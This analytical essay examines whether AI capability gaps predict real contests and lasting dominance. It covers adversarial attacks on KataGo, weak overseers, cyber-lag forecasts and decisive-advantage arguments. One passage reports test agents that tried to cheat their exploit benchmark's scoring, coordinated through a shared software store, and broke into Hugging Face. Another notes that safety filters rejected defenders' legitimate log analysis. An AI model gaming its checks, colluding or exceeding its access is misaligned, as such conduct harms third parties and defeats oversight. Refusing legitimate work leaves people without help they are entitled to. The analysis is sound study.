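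Conversely, a student with a low PGR may still be a good overseer when the task is easy to check. If the supervisor scores 97%, the student 97.2% and the ceiling is 99%, the PGR is only 10%, but the student may still oversee well if its opponent cannot find and exploit the few cases it gets wrong. To learn which situation applies, an evaluator has to train the overseer on weak labels, measure how often a capable model can get past it, and report that rate alongside the PGR.

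## Do gap scores predict who wins

No gap score, including a high PGR, guarantees success against a real opponent. Evaluators therefore need to test each score by using it to predict contests that weren't used to produce it, then counting how often the predictions are correct.

### Fitting some results and predicting others

The simplest test is to hold back some of the results and predict them from the rest. In the earlier invented example of three systems playing 60 games per pairing, A beat B 42–18 and B beat C 42–18. Each result implies a gap of 147 rating points, so A should be 294 points above C and win about 51 of their 60 games. A won 46, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the cyclic version, A beat B 59–1 and B beat C 59–1, so A should win practically every game against C, but C won that series 31–29. Ratings fitted to all three series looked normal, but holding one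 series back exposes the problem.

Naming the right favourite isn't enough, because a gap also implies how often the favourite should win. Forecasts are calibrated if favourites given a 70% chance win about 70% of the time. The Brier score measures the error of a set of forecasts:

Brier score = average of (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss

Lower is better. The table shows the score for favourites that really do win 70% of the time.

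| Forecast for the favourite | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.29 |

A rating list that ranks every system correctly but exaggerates the gaps between them can produce forecasts no better than a coin toss, or even worse. Checking whether predicted win rates match actual ones takes a lot of data. An evaluator needs about 150 contests to have a good chance of telling favourites that win 70% of the time from favourites that win 80%.

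Forecasters also have to write down their predictions before the result is known. Miller, in *Registering Theory-Based Predictions in Political Science*, observes that scholars often publish predictions in a form that can't be scored rigorously, and proposes that they register them in advance. Statements about AI gaps have the same weakness, because "six months behind" can't be scored as a forecast unless someone specifies what should happen in six months.

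Most of the evidence comes from testing ratings on games held back from a single contest. Ratings usually forecast these games well, even when the games violate Elo's assumptions. This is the easiest setting for prediction, because the test games closely resemble the games used to fit the ratings.

There is less evidence on whether scores from one contest predict results in another, and it is mixed. Claude Fable 5.2's lead of about 170 points over GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index implies that it would win 73% of direct contests, while their Game Arena ratings imply 56%. The favourite was the same in both, but using 73% as the forecast for the Game Arena games would have given a Brier score of about 0.27, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. Broad scales do better when the models are far apart. Across such models, Ho and colleagues' capability estimates predicted the length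 of task that each could complete.

There is almost no evidence from AI on whether gap scores predict outcomes outside tests. Nobody has published a set of gap-based forecasts about real contests along with the results. The available evidence consists of a striking failure in a game, one well-documented break-in, a coincidence of dates in cybersecurity, and a longer record from wars between states.

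### How amateurs' prey beat a superhuman program

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, far above the best human players. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search examines possible continuations before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat KataGo.

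These adversaries learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against themselves. When they searched ahead, they used KataGo's network to predict its replies. They could query that network but not read its parameters. They began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as they started winning.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

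They repeated the attack on the repaired program and produced a different adversary, using 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack works even when KataGo searches far more than is necessary to beat any human.

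Ordinary amateurs beat both adversaries. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the second adversary's games and learned to use its trick without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring trick was already under way. The original adversary got steadily worse against the new versions and won none of 50 games against one released in May 2023, although that version was searching only lightly. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, using about half as much compute again as the original attack, and it started winning again with a slight variation on the trick.

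| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Games | Adversary won | Equivalent lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | +623 |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% | +263 |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% | +164 |
| Repaired, after further attack training | 4,096 | 400 | 47% | −21 |
| Repaired, after further attack training | 100,000 | 40 | 17.5% | −269 |

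More search and the repair both helped, but neither removed the weakness. KataGo still lost most of the games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour even on a powerful home computer. The repair increased the resources needed for an attack, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make an attack impractical.

### What the KataGo result means for ratings

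No single rating can describe the adversary. Its rating would have to be about 620 points above KataGo's to fit its results against KataGo, but below the amateurs' ratings to fit its losses to them. These results form a much more extreme cycle than the one among AlphaGo versions and Zen. The cycle is also near the top of the game, where Czarnecki and colleagues expected few.

KataGo's rating remained accurate for the opponents it was based on, and KataGo still beats professionals. But the rating didn't predict the result against an adversary that had never been in the pool and had prepared only for KataGo. Ratings measure average performance against the opponents that happened to be in the pool, while the adversary tested KataGo's worst case.

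Exploitability measures a player's worst case, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain against it beyond what perfect play would allow. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a game as large as Go, but any successful adversary sets a lower limit on it. An evaluator could therefore publish both a system's rating and the win rate of an adversary trained with a stated amount of compute. KataGo was rated superhuman, yet an adversary trained with 14% of KataGo's training compute beat it in 97% of games.

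The adversary was weak at Go and beat KataGo only under narrow conditions. It had a lot of resources, including a copy of KataGo and thousands of processor-days of practice. KataGo also couldn't learn during or between games, whereas a human champion who lost a ring of stones this way would probably watch for it next time. Without retraining, the adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other strong programs, though people using the same trick have beaten those programs too. Wang and colleagues also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

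How well a rating predicts a real contest therefore depends partly on whether the rival can practise against a copy of the system. Anyone can do that with an open-weight model, and the human wins against other Go programs suggest that a trick learned on an open system can sometimes work on a closed one. Such tricks are less of a danger to two chatbots competing for customers, because neither wins by making the other blunder.

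### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The break-in is one of the few real contests for which researchers have detailed records of the attackers and the defender has described its use of AI.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts. METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them found one another through a software store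 they all used, which they turned into a message board.

The attack developed quickly:

- **10 July:** an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board.
- **11 July:** agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose unrelated data. By the afternoon they were running their own programs on those servers and moving through the internal network. About 700 agents took part in the attack.
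- **12 July:** many of the agents' runs ended at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity dropped.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face cut off the remaining access.

About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests. METR used AI agents to read most of the transcripts and expects some mistakes in the details.

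Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the defender's account of the intrusion. An unnamed language model that sorts security alerts helped flag it. Staff then tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but safety filters rejected the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The attackers had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered public models or data.

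The incident is a flawed test of gap scores, although it could be summarised as a stronger attacker getting in and a defender with a weaker model getting it out. GLM-5.2 analysed the logs after another system had raised the alarm, but it wasn't resisting the attack. People fixed the fault, rebuilt the machines and replaced the credentials. The gap was also never measured. GPT-5.5 had scored about twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but nobody has published a score for the research model, which OpenAI has since encrypted and withdrawn from use. Even with that score, a test of exploit writing would be a poor guide to how well GLM-5.2 reads logs.

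Even the winner depends on how winning is defined. Hugging Face lost in the sense that the attackers got in, but it then removed them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face had already revoked the stolen credentials when OpenAI asked for help doing so on 20 July. But so many runs had ended on 12 July that the defenders weren't solely responsible for the attack's decline. The agents also failed at their own goal. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for the test's answers, but METR later found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. They were trying to get round a check on their methods that OpenAI had never switched on.

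A single outcome would be weak evidence even if it were clear. Suppose an attacker with this lead has a 90% chance of getting in under one theory and a 50% chance under another. One successful break-in favours the first theory by a factor of only 1.8. If attackers succeeded in 18 of 20 comparable attempts, the factor would be about 1,600. However, nobody has a list of comparable attempts, and failed attempts are much less likely to become public, so counting only known break-ins would make attackers look almost unbeatable.

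The case is better evidence about what is possible. It shows that AI agents can break into a working company's network, which no simulated network could prove, and that the models a defender can use may be weaker than the best ones on the market. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish a cyber test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing. GLM-5.2 was the more useful model for the staff at Hugging Face that week, regardless of how the two ranked.

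Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues from the break-in that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The break-in doesn't settle the argument, but Papadatos has the better case for organisations like hospitals. Hugging Face is an AI company that could run a large model on its own computers at short notice, and most hospitals couldn't.

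### Does the open-weight lag give defenders time?

AISI treats its measured lag of four to seven months as a preparation window for defenders. This uses a gap score to forecast real-world events, and the forecast could be wrong even if the measured lag is accurate.

It assumes that attackers depend on open-weight models, that defenders can get and use the closed ones, and that a lack of capability is what currently holds attackers back. The time that defenders really have is roughly

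usable time = lag + attackers' delay in adopting the new model − defenders' wait for access − time to find, repair and install

Suppose the lag is six months and attackers need two more months to put the new model to work. Defenders wait one month for access and take four to make repairs, so they finish three months before the attackers are ready. If the attackers can buy stolen or resold access to the closed model, the lag is zero and the same defenders finish three months late. These figures are invented, but each of the other delays matters as much as the lag, and evaluators measure only the lag.

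On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). September is five months after the April jump in hacking ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. That lag is within AISI's range, so the forecast seems to have come true.

The details don't support that reading. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that attackers could already have had every ability the tools gave them. If attackers had just gained April's frontier abilities, some of the attacks should have been of a kind they couldn't manage before. Open-weight models hadn't clearly caught up by then either, since Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution in its July ExploitBench tests, while Mythos Preview had achieved it.

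Many attackers don't seem to be waiting for the newest open model. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike says that older models work well enough for many of the groups it tracks (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a common type of database flaw. Other attackers get unauthorised access to hosted models from what the NCSC calls "illegal API resellers", so the open-weight lag doesn't affect them.

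Better attack software could explain the rise in attacks just as well. The NCSC names Artex as the most prominent of several frameworks that professionals built to test networks and criminals now use. If a framework makes an old model good enough to find neglected flaws, attacks can increase even if the gap between open and closed models stays the same.

The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because AISI's range covers four calendar months and an analyst can start counting from any important release. The predicted window is June to September if counted from Claude Opus 4.6 in February, August to November from Mythos Preview in April, and October to January from Claude Fable 5 in June. A rise in any month from June 2026 to January 2027 would have matched at least one of these windows.

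Even the date of the rise is uncertain. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing record numbers of fixes but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported much the same on 3 November. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise had begun in September. Victims may have reported incidents late, or the agency may have been counting different things, since AI-assisted attacks can increase without an equal increase in successful ones. Without monthly figures, readers can't tell how sharp the rise was or whether it began in September.

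The preparation window is still useful as advice, because defenders who repair old weaknesses now will be better off whenever attackers improve. The NCSC thinks good standard practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. But that advice doesn't depend on the lag. Chismon, an NCSC official who co-wrote the November report, also argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so they may gain less from each month than AISI's description suggests.

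A recent result allows a fairer test. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. If the lag of four to seven months holds, counting from the NCSC's announcement on 1 December, an open-weight model should do the same between April and July 2027. Anyone can register that forecast today and score it next summer. Testing whether the delay protects anyone is harder, because it would require monthly counts of break-ins that require the new ability, both at organisations that used the closed models to prepare and at similar ones that did not.

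### A longer record from disputes between states

International relations has been using a gap measure for decades, and has enough past contests to test it. The capability ratio compares the resources of two states:

capability ratio = A's capabilities ÷ (A's capabilities + B's capabilities)

The usual index of capabilities combines military spending and personnel with population, energy use and steel production. A state with three times its rival's resources has a ratio of 0.75. If that ratio were its chance of winning, the advantage would equal 191 rating points.

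Scholars had been using the ratio as their standard measure of relative military power. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested how well it predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which states threaten or use force against each other. In the summary that accompanies their data, they describe the ratio as "barely better than random guessing".

Part of the reason may be that states choose their disputes. A weak state that expects to lose will often give way before a dispute starts, unless it has an advantage that the index doesn't measure, such as an ally or a stronger will to fight. The disputes that do happen would then be the ones in which the ratio is least informative. The same could apply to hacking, since attackers pick their targets and the most one-sided contests may never take place. A gap could therefore have a large effect on who starts a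 contest and still be a poor predictor of who wins it.

But the ratio itself is also part of the problem, because Carroll and Kenkel got better predictions by combining the information differently. They used machine learning to fit a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, to the results of past disputes. *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, a short account of the research, explains that the score draws on the same data sources as the ratio. Replacing the ratio with the score improved predictions across many existing studies of pairs of states. It also changed a conclusion about when conflict starts, which now appears most likely when the stronger state receives fewer benefits than the weaker one.

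The improvement suggests that a gap measure should be fitted to the outcome it is supposed to predict. AI capability indices, like the old ratio, are not. Epoch AI fits its index to benchmark scores and CAISI weights its domains equally, and neither choice is based on who wins a contract or keeps an intruder out. The same scores might forecast better if they were weighted by how well they predicted real results. Carroll and Kenkel could do this because historians had recorded the outcomes of past disputes, including those in which the stronger side lost. Nobody has yet compiled such a record for contests between AI systems.

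## When a lead becomes lasting dominance

A gap score that correctly predicts one contest may fail to predict the next, because the loser can adapt. Dominance means winning the real contest repeatedly, even after the rival adapts. Some strategists think an AI lead of a few months could be enough to achieve this, while others expect any such lead to disappear. Much of the disagreement is about how much progress can happen in a few months.

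### The same lag, a different ratio

If capability doubles at a steady rate, a lag converts into a ratio:

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If progress speeds up, a follower can stay exactly eight months behind while the ratio between the leader and the follower grows. An eight-month lead is two doublings, or a factor of 4, when each doubling takes four months, and eight doublings, or a factor of 256, when each takes one month. In Jones's toy game, where the odds of winning equal the ratio of the players' resources, a player with 4 times the opponent's resources wins 80% of games, and a player with 256 times wins 99.6%.

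The factor matters only if ratios of the measured quantity are meaningful. Ratios of ECI scores aren't, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Time horizons can be compared as ratios because they are durations. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. scaling01 estimates that time horizons in software engineering double about every four months, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a range of four to seven. At those rates, a model eight months ahead can handle tasks 2.2 to 4 times as long.

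For a lead to become lasting dominance, the measured quantity also has to determine who wins the competition. If the leader's model can do eight-hour tasks and the follower's can do two-hour tasks, a customer whose jobs take a day may find only the leader's model useful, but one whose jobs take an hour has little reason to pay more for it.

### How a small lead could grow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead sufficient "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). His argument depends on timing. Suppose AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and then only three more months to become vastly superhuman. A project that starts six months early finishes three months before its rival's AI reaches the self-improvement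 stage. The leading project therefore has a period in which nobody can match it, even though both progress at the same speed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from much better ones.

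Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a lead in AI could become lasting dominance even without a sudden jump. He thinks a great power with a 30-year technological lead at almost any time since the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the rest of the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead shrinks to between three years and about four months. He puts the chance that one project gets such an opportunity at 30% or more. The historical claim rests on his own impression of past wars, and he calls the post an argument by analogy.

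His model of how a project gets that far ahead is more useful. Each project can use everything that is public plus whatever it keeps secret, so the leader only has to out-invent the next-best project, not the rest of the world, and keep the results to itself. Suppose the leader makes ten discoveries a month, its nearest rival makes nine, and every secret leaks after a year. After a year, the leader holds 120 secrets and the rival 108, and the gap stays at 12. If AI makes both projects ten times faster but secrets still take a year to leak, the gap grows to 120. If secrets also leak ten times faster, it stays at 12.

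Kokotajlo expects leaks to speed up much less than research, because people will still run companies and spy agencies. This is the weakest step in his argument, since AI agents can also steal secrets, and he admits he isn't confident about it.

### Evidence from AI that does AI research

The gap would grow even faster if each project's discoveries also sped up its own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) focuses on the case where AI systems improve the algorithms, data and training methods for their successors without needing more chips. It considers this possible, based on preliminary evidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes two ways progress feeds back into research. AI can take over a larger share of research tasks, or it can get more research out of the same computing power on the tasks it already does.

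Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured something close to the second. They gave 20 models eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model proposed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them on a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours, and the model interpreted the results. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the expert behind that attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed.

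Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the expert's computing time. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

On these trends, a six-month lead corresponds to a factor of 4 in research efficiency but only 1.3 in final results. The first figure is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the doubling time implies a factor between 2.3 and 11.5. A laboratory in a hurry benefits from the larger factor, but the benefit falls closer to the smaller one if the laboratory has time to let every experiment run to the end.

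Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found that every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so the result may not reflect a limit on self-improvement. The test allows only 40 hours on one chip, which may not give anyone much opportunity to invent something.

The tasks are also tidier than most research, because the model gets quick and accurate scores. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The test doesn't measure how well a model chooses problems worth solving. Putting the new trend into an existing forecasting model raised the probability from 51% to 88% that better experimental judgement alone would lead to runaway progress. Jaffe and Sherburn call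 this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, which seems right for a trend less than a year old.

The results are good evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but weaker evidence that the leader will pull away. A rival that can buy access to Opus 5.5 gets the same help with its experiments, so the feedback favours the leader mainly when it keeps its best model to itself. A rival can also make up some of the lead by spending more. Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, and it became 1.38 times as efficient for 53% more money. That is worth 1.4 months on the trend, although the margin of error includes no gain.

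### Copying, theft and slow deployment

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead would be decisive. They imagine AI progress as numbered capability levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could dominate one at level 29. If so, dominance would require a large lead, which rivals have several ways to prevent.

Imitation is the cheapest way for a follower to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so moving the frontier forward costs more than catching up to it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that early leads in AI last, and says the most important reason may be how fast computational efficiency improves. Followers can also train on the leader's output. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*,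 the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable 5's outputs could have influenced only the last stage of K3's development.

Distillation may close some gaps but not others, because abilities that the leader's safety filters block are harder to copy. The Decoder suggests this could explain why K3 is close to the frontier on general tests but far behind on ExploitBench. The same pattern would appear if Moonshot had put less effort into K3's hacking ability. If The Decoder's explanation is right, a lead would last longest in the abilities that the leader blocks.

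A rival could also steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means protection against the best-resourced state attackers. Stealing a model's parameters could immediately erase a lead of any size if the thief had the chips and skill to run the model. But imitation may become harder as the gap grows. Bostrom notes that a follower who is too far behind may be unable to use the leader's advances.

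Deployment takes time as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and factories can't build those as fast as a laboratory can train a model. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power would require undermining its ability to retaliate. If AI spreads gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, other states could probably keep up. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes the same point about electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich without making his country dominant. The comparison assumes that AI is no more transformative than electricity, which believers in an intelligence explosion dispute.

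A rival that expects to lose may act before the lead becomes decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) accepts that a small lead could compound into a much larger one, and warns that other governments might fear for their countries' survival. Sabotage or a missile strike on a data centre could stop the leader's progress almost at once. A very fast takeoff would also make it harder for the leader to control its own systems, and without that control it wouldn't have the advantage.

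The atomic bomb supports both sides of the argument. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did, so a leader can keep a long lead despite leaks. But those four years didn't give the United States lasting dominance, because even a lead large enough to be decisive has to be used before it ends.

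### When attack and defence both improve

A lead can also lose its value without shrinking. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the added investment often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

In their model of hacking, a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D, each at random. The attacker can use only those that the defender missed:

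expected usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

Neither side can find more than N flaws, the total number that exist. If there are ten and each side finds three, there is a 70% chance that the defender missed any given flaw the attacker found, so the attacker can expect 2.1 usable flaws. The table also covers an attacker that puts in twice the defender's effort.

| Flaws the defender finds, out of 10 | Usable flaws, equal effort | Usable flaws, attacker makes twice the effort |
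|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more openings. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "gap exploitation". As the defender approaches complete coverage, few openings remain, which they call "defensive saturation". The attacker with a constant 2-to-1 advantage gains most from that advantage in the middle of the table and nothing at the end.

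They find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in a long border and a large one can cover all of it. The pattern doesn't hold for missile defense. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping one missile, then on average five of ten missiles get past ten interceptors, and 50 of 100 get past 100. More investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because a defender probably can't build enough interceptors to stop every missile.

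In this model, AI that makes flaws easier to find has the same effect as extra effort by both sides. If both sides use similar AI, they will also tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. But the basic model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws and that the defender fixes every flaw it finds, while real repairs are often late or incomplete. Defenders of large systems also need to find almost every flaw. If a system has 1,000 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 99% of them, the attacker can still use about ten. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in most software, so nobody can tell whether today's attackers and defenders are near the top or bottom of the table. Better AI could therefore make the next few years worse for defenders even if it eventually makes their systems safer.

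### What capability scores leave out

A capability score usually describes one copy of a model, while a country or company can run as many copies as its chips allow. scaling01 argues that in an all-out contest, it would matter whether a side had a million of the newest chips or only older, slower ones. An evaluator could add this by estimating how much work each side can finish in a day:

daily output = copies running × tasks each copy attempts per day × success rate

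Suppose the leader's model succeeds on 80% of tasks and the follower's on 70%, a gap of 94 rating points. If the leader can also run five times as many copies at the same speed, it completes 5.7 times as much work as the follower. This calculation overstates the advantage when tasks depend on one another. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round.

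Access to targets and data also affects what a model can achieve. An average hacking model with a stolen password may get further than an excellent one without it, and a company with years of customer records can use a model for work that a newcomer can't. A test could account for this by giving each side the access it would have in practice. Where that is uncertain, the evaluator could run the test with and without the access and weight the results by how likely each side is to get it.

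Adoption can even change who is ahead. An evaluator can measure it by dating a capability from its regular use instead of its release:

lag in use = lag in release + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

If the leader releases a model six months before the follower, but its hospitals take 12 months to adopt it and the follower's take four, the lag in use is minus two months, meaning the follower's patients benefit first. Adoption times differ between hospitals, armies and software companies, so each sector needs its own estimate of the lag.

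These adjustments are better reported alongside the capability gap than combined with it. Readers couldn't tell from a single number whether a country was behind because of its models, which it might fix by copying, or because of its chips, which it couldn't fix that way.

### Policies that depend on who is ahead

US policy aims to protect the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a Trump administration executive order that promises to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Washington's main tool has been export controls on advanced chips, which began in October 2022. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when the controls began, and that it had seemingly shrunk to weeks by July 2026, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The article appeared in the South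 China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The ECI, however, puts K3 several months behind.

Neither figure shows whether the controls work. That would require an estimate of how far behind Chinese developers would be without the controls, and evidence that those developers have obeyed them. Kratsios also alleges that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. If so, the size of K3's lag partly reflects evasion of the controls.

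Almost everyone in this debate has a reason to overstate or understate the gap, and the same estimate can support opposite policies. Officials can cite a wide gap as proof that the controls work and a narrow one as a reason to tighten them. A chip seller can cite the narrow gap as proof that the controls have failed. AI companies that want lighter regulation also benefit from a narrow gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed some rules, such as those on copyrighted training material, by arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China.

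Some company safety commitments also depend on rivals. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. To apply this commitment, OpenAI would have to forecast the rival's progress and judge its values, and it has a commercial reason to underrate both.

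The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To apply this rule, OpenAI would need to measure the rival system's capability in absolute terms and test its safeguards. The size of the gap between the companies would not matter. The rule gave OpenAI an incentive to exaggerate how dangerous the rival's system was. However, the framework also required OpenAI to confirm that the risk had changed and to announce any adjustment, so that outsiders could object.

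A company could also promise to slow down only while it leads. It would then have a reason to report that its rivals had caught up, and to compare them with its released models instead of the better ones it uses internally. An outside evaluator with access to the unreleased models would be the obvious safeguard.

Whether to race at all can depend on the same estimates. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two countries. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the 4 to 3 because a lead may not prove decisive, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. In their table, however, racing still scores the same as holding back when the rival holds back, and better when the rival races. Their case against racing therefore depends on changing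 what the rival does, through cooperation or deterrence.

One deterrence proposal, by Hendrycks and colleagues, would have states threaten to sabotage any project that tried to build superintelligent AI. To do that, governments would need to know how close a rival is to a decisive capability, which is harder to estimate than any published lag. The leader has a strong reason to hide its progress, but a rival that can't see how far ahead the leader is may assume the worst and attack too early.
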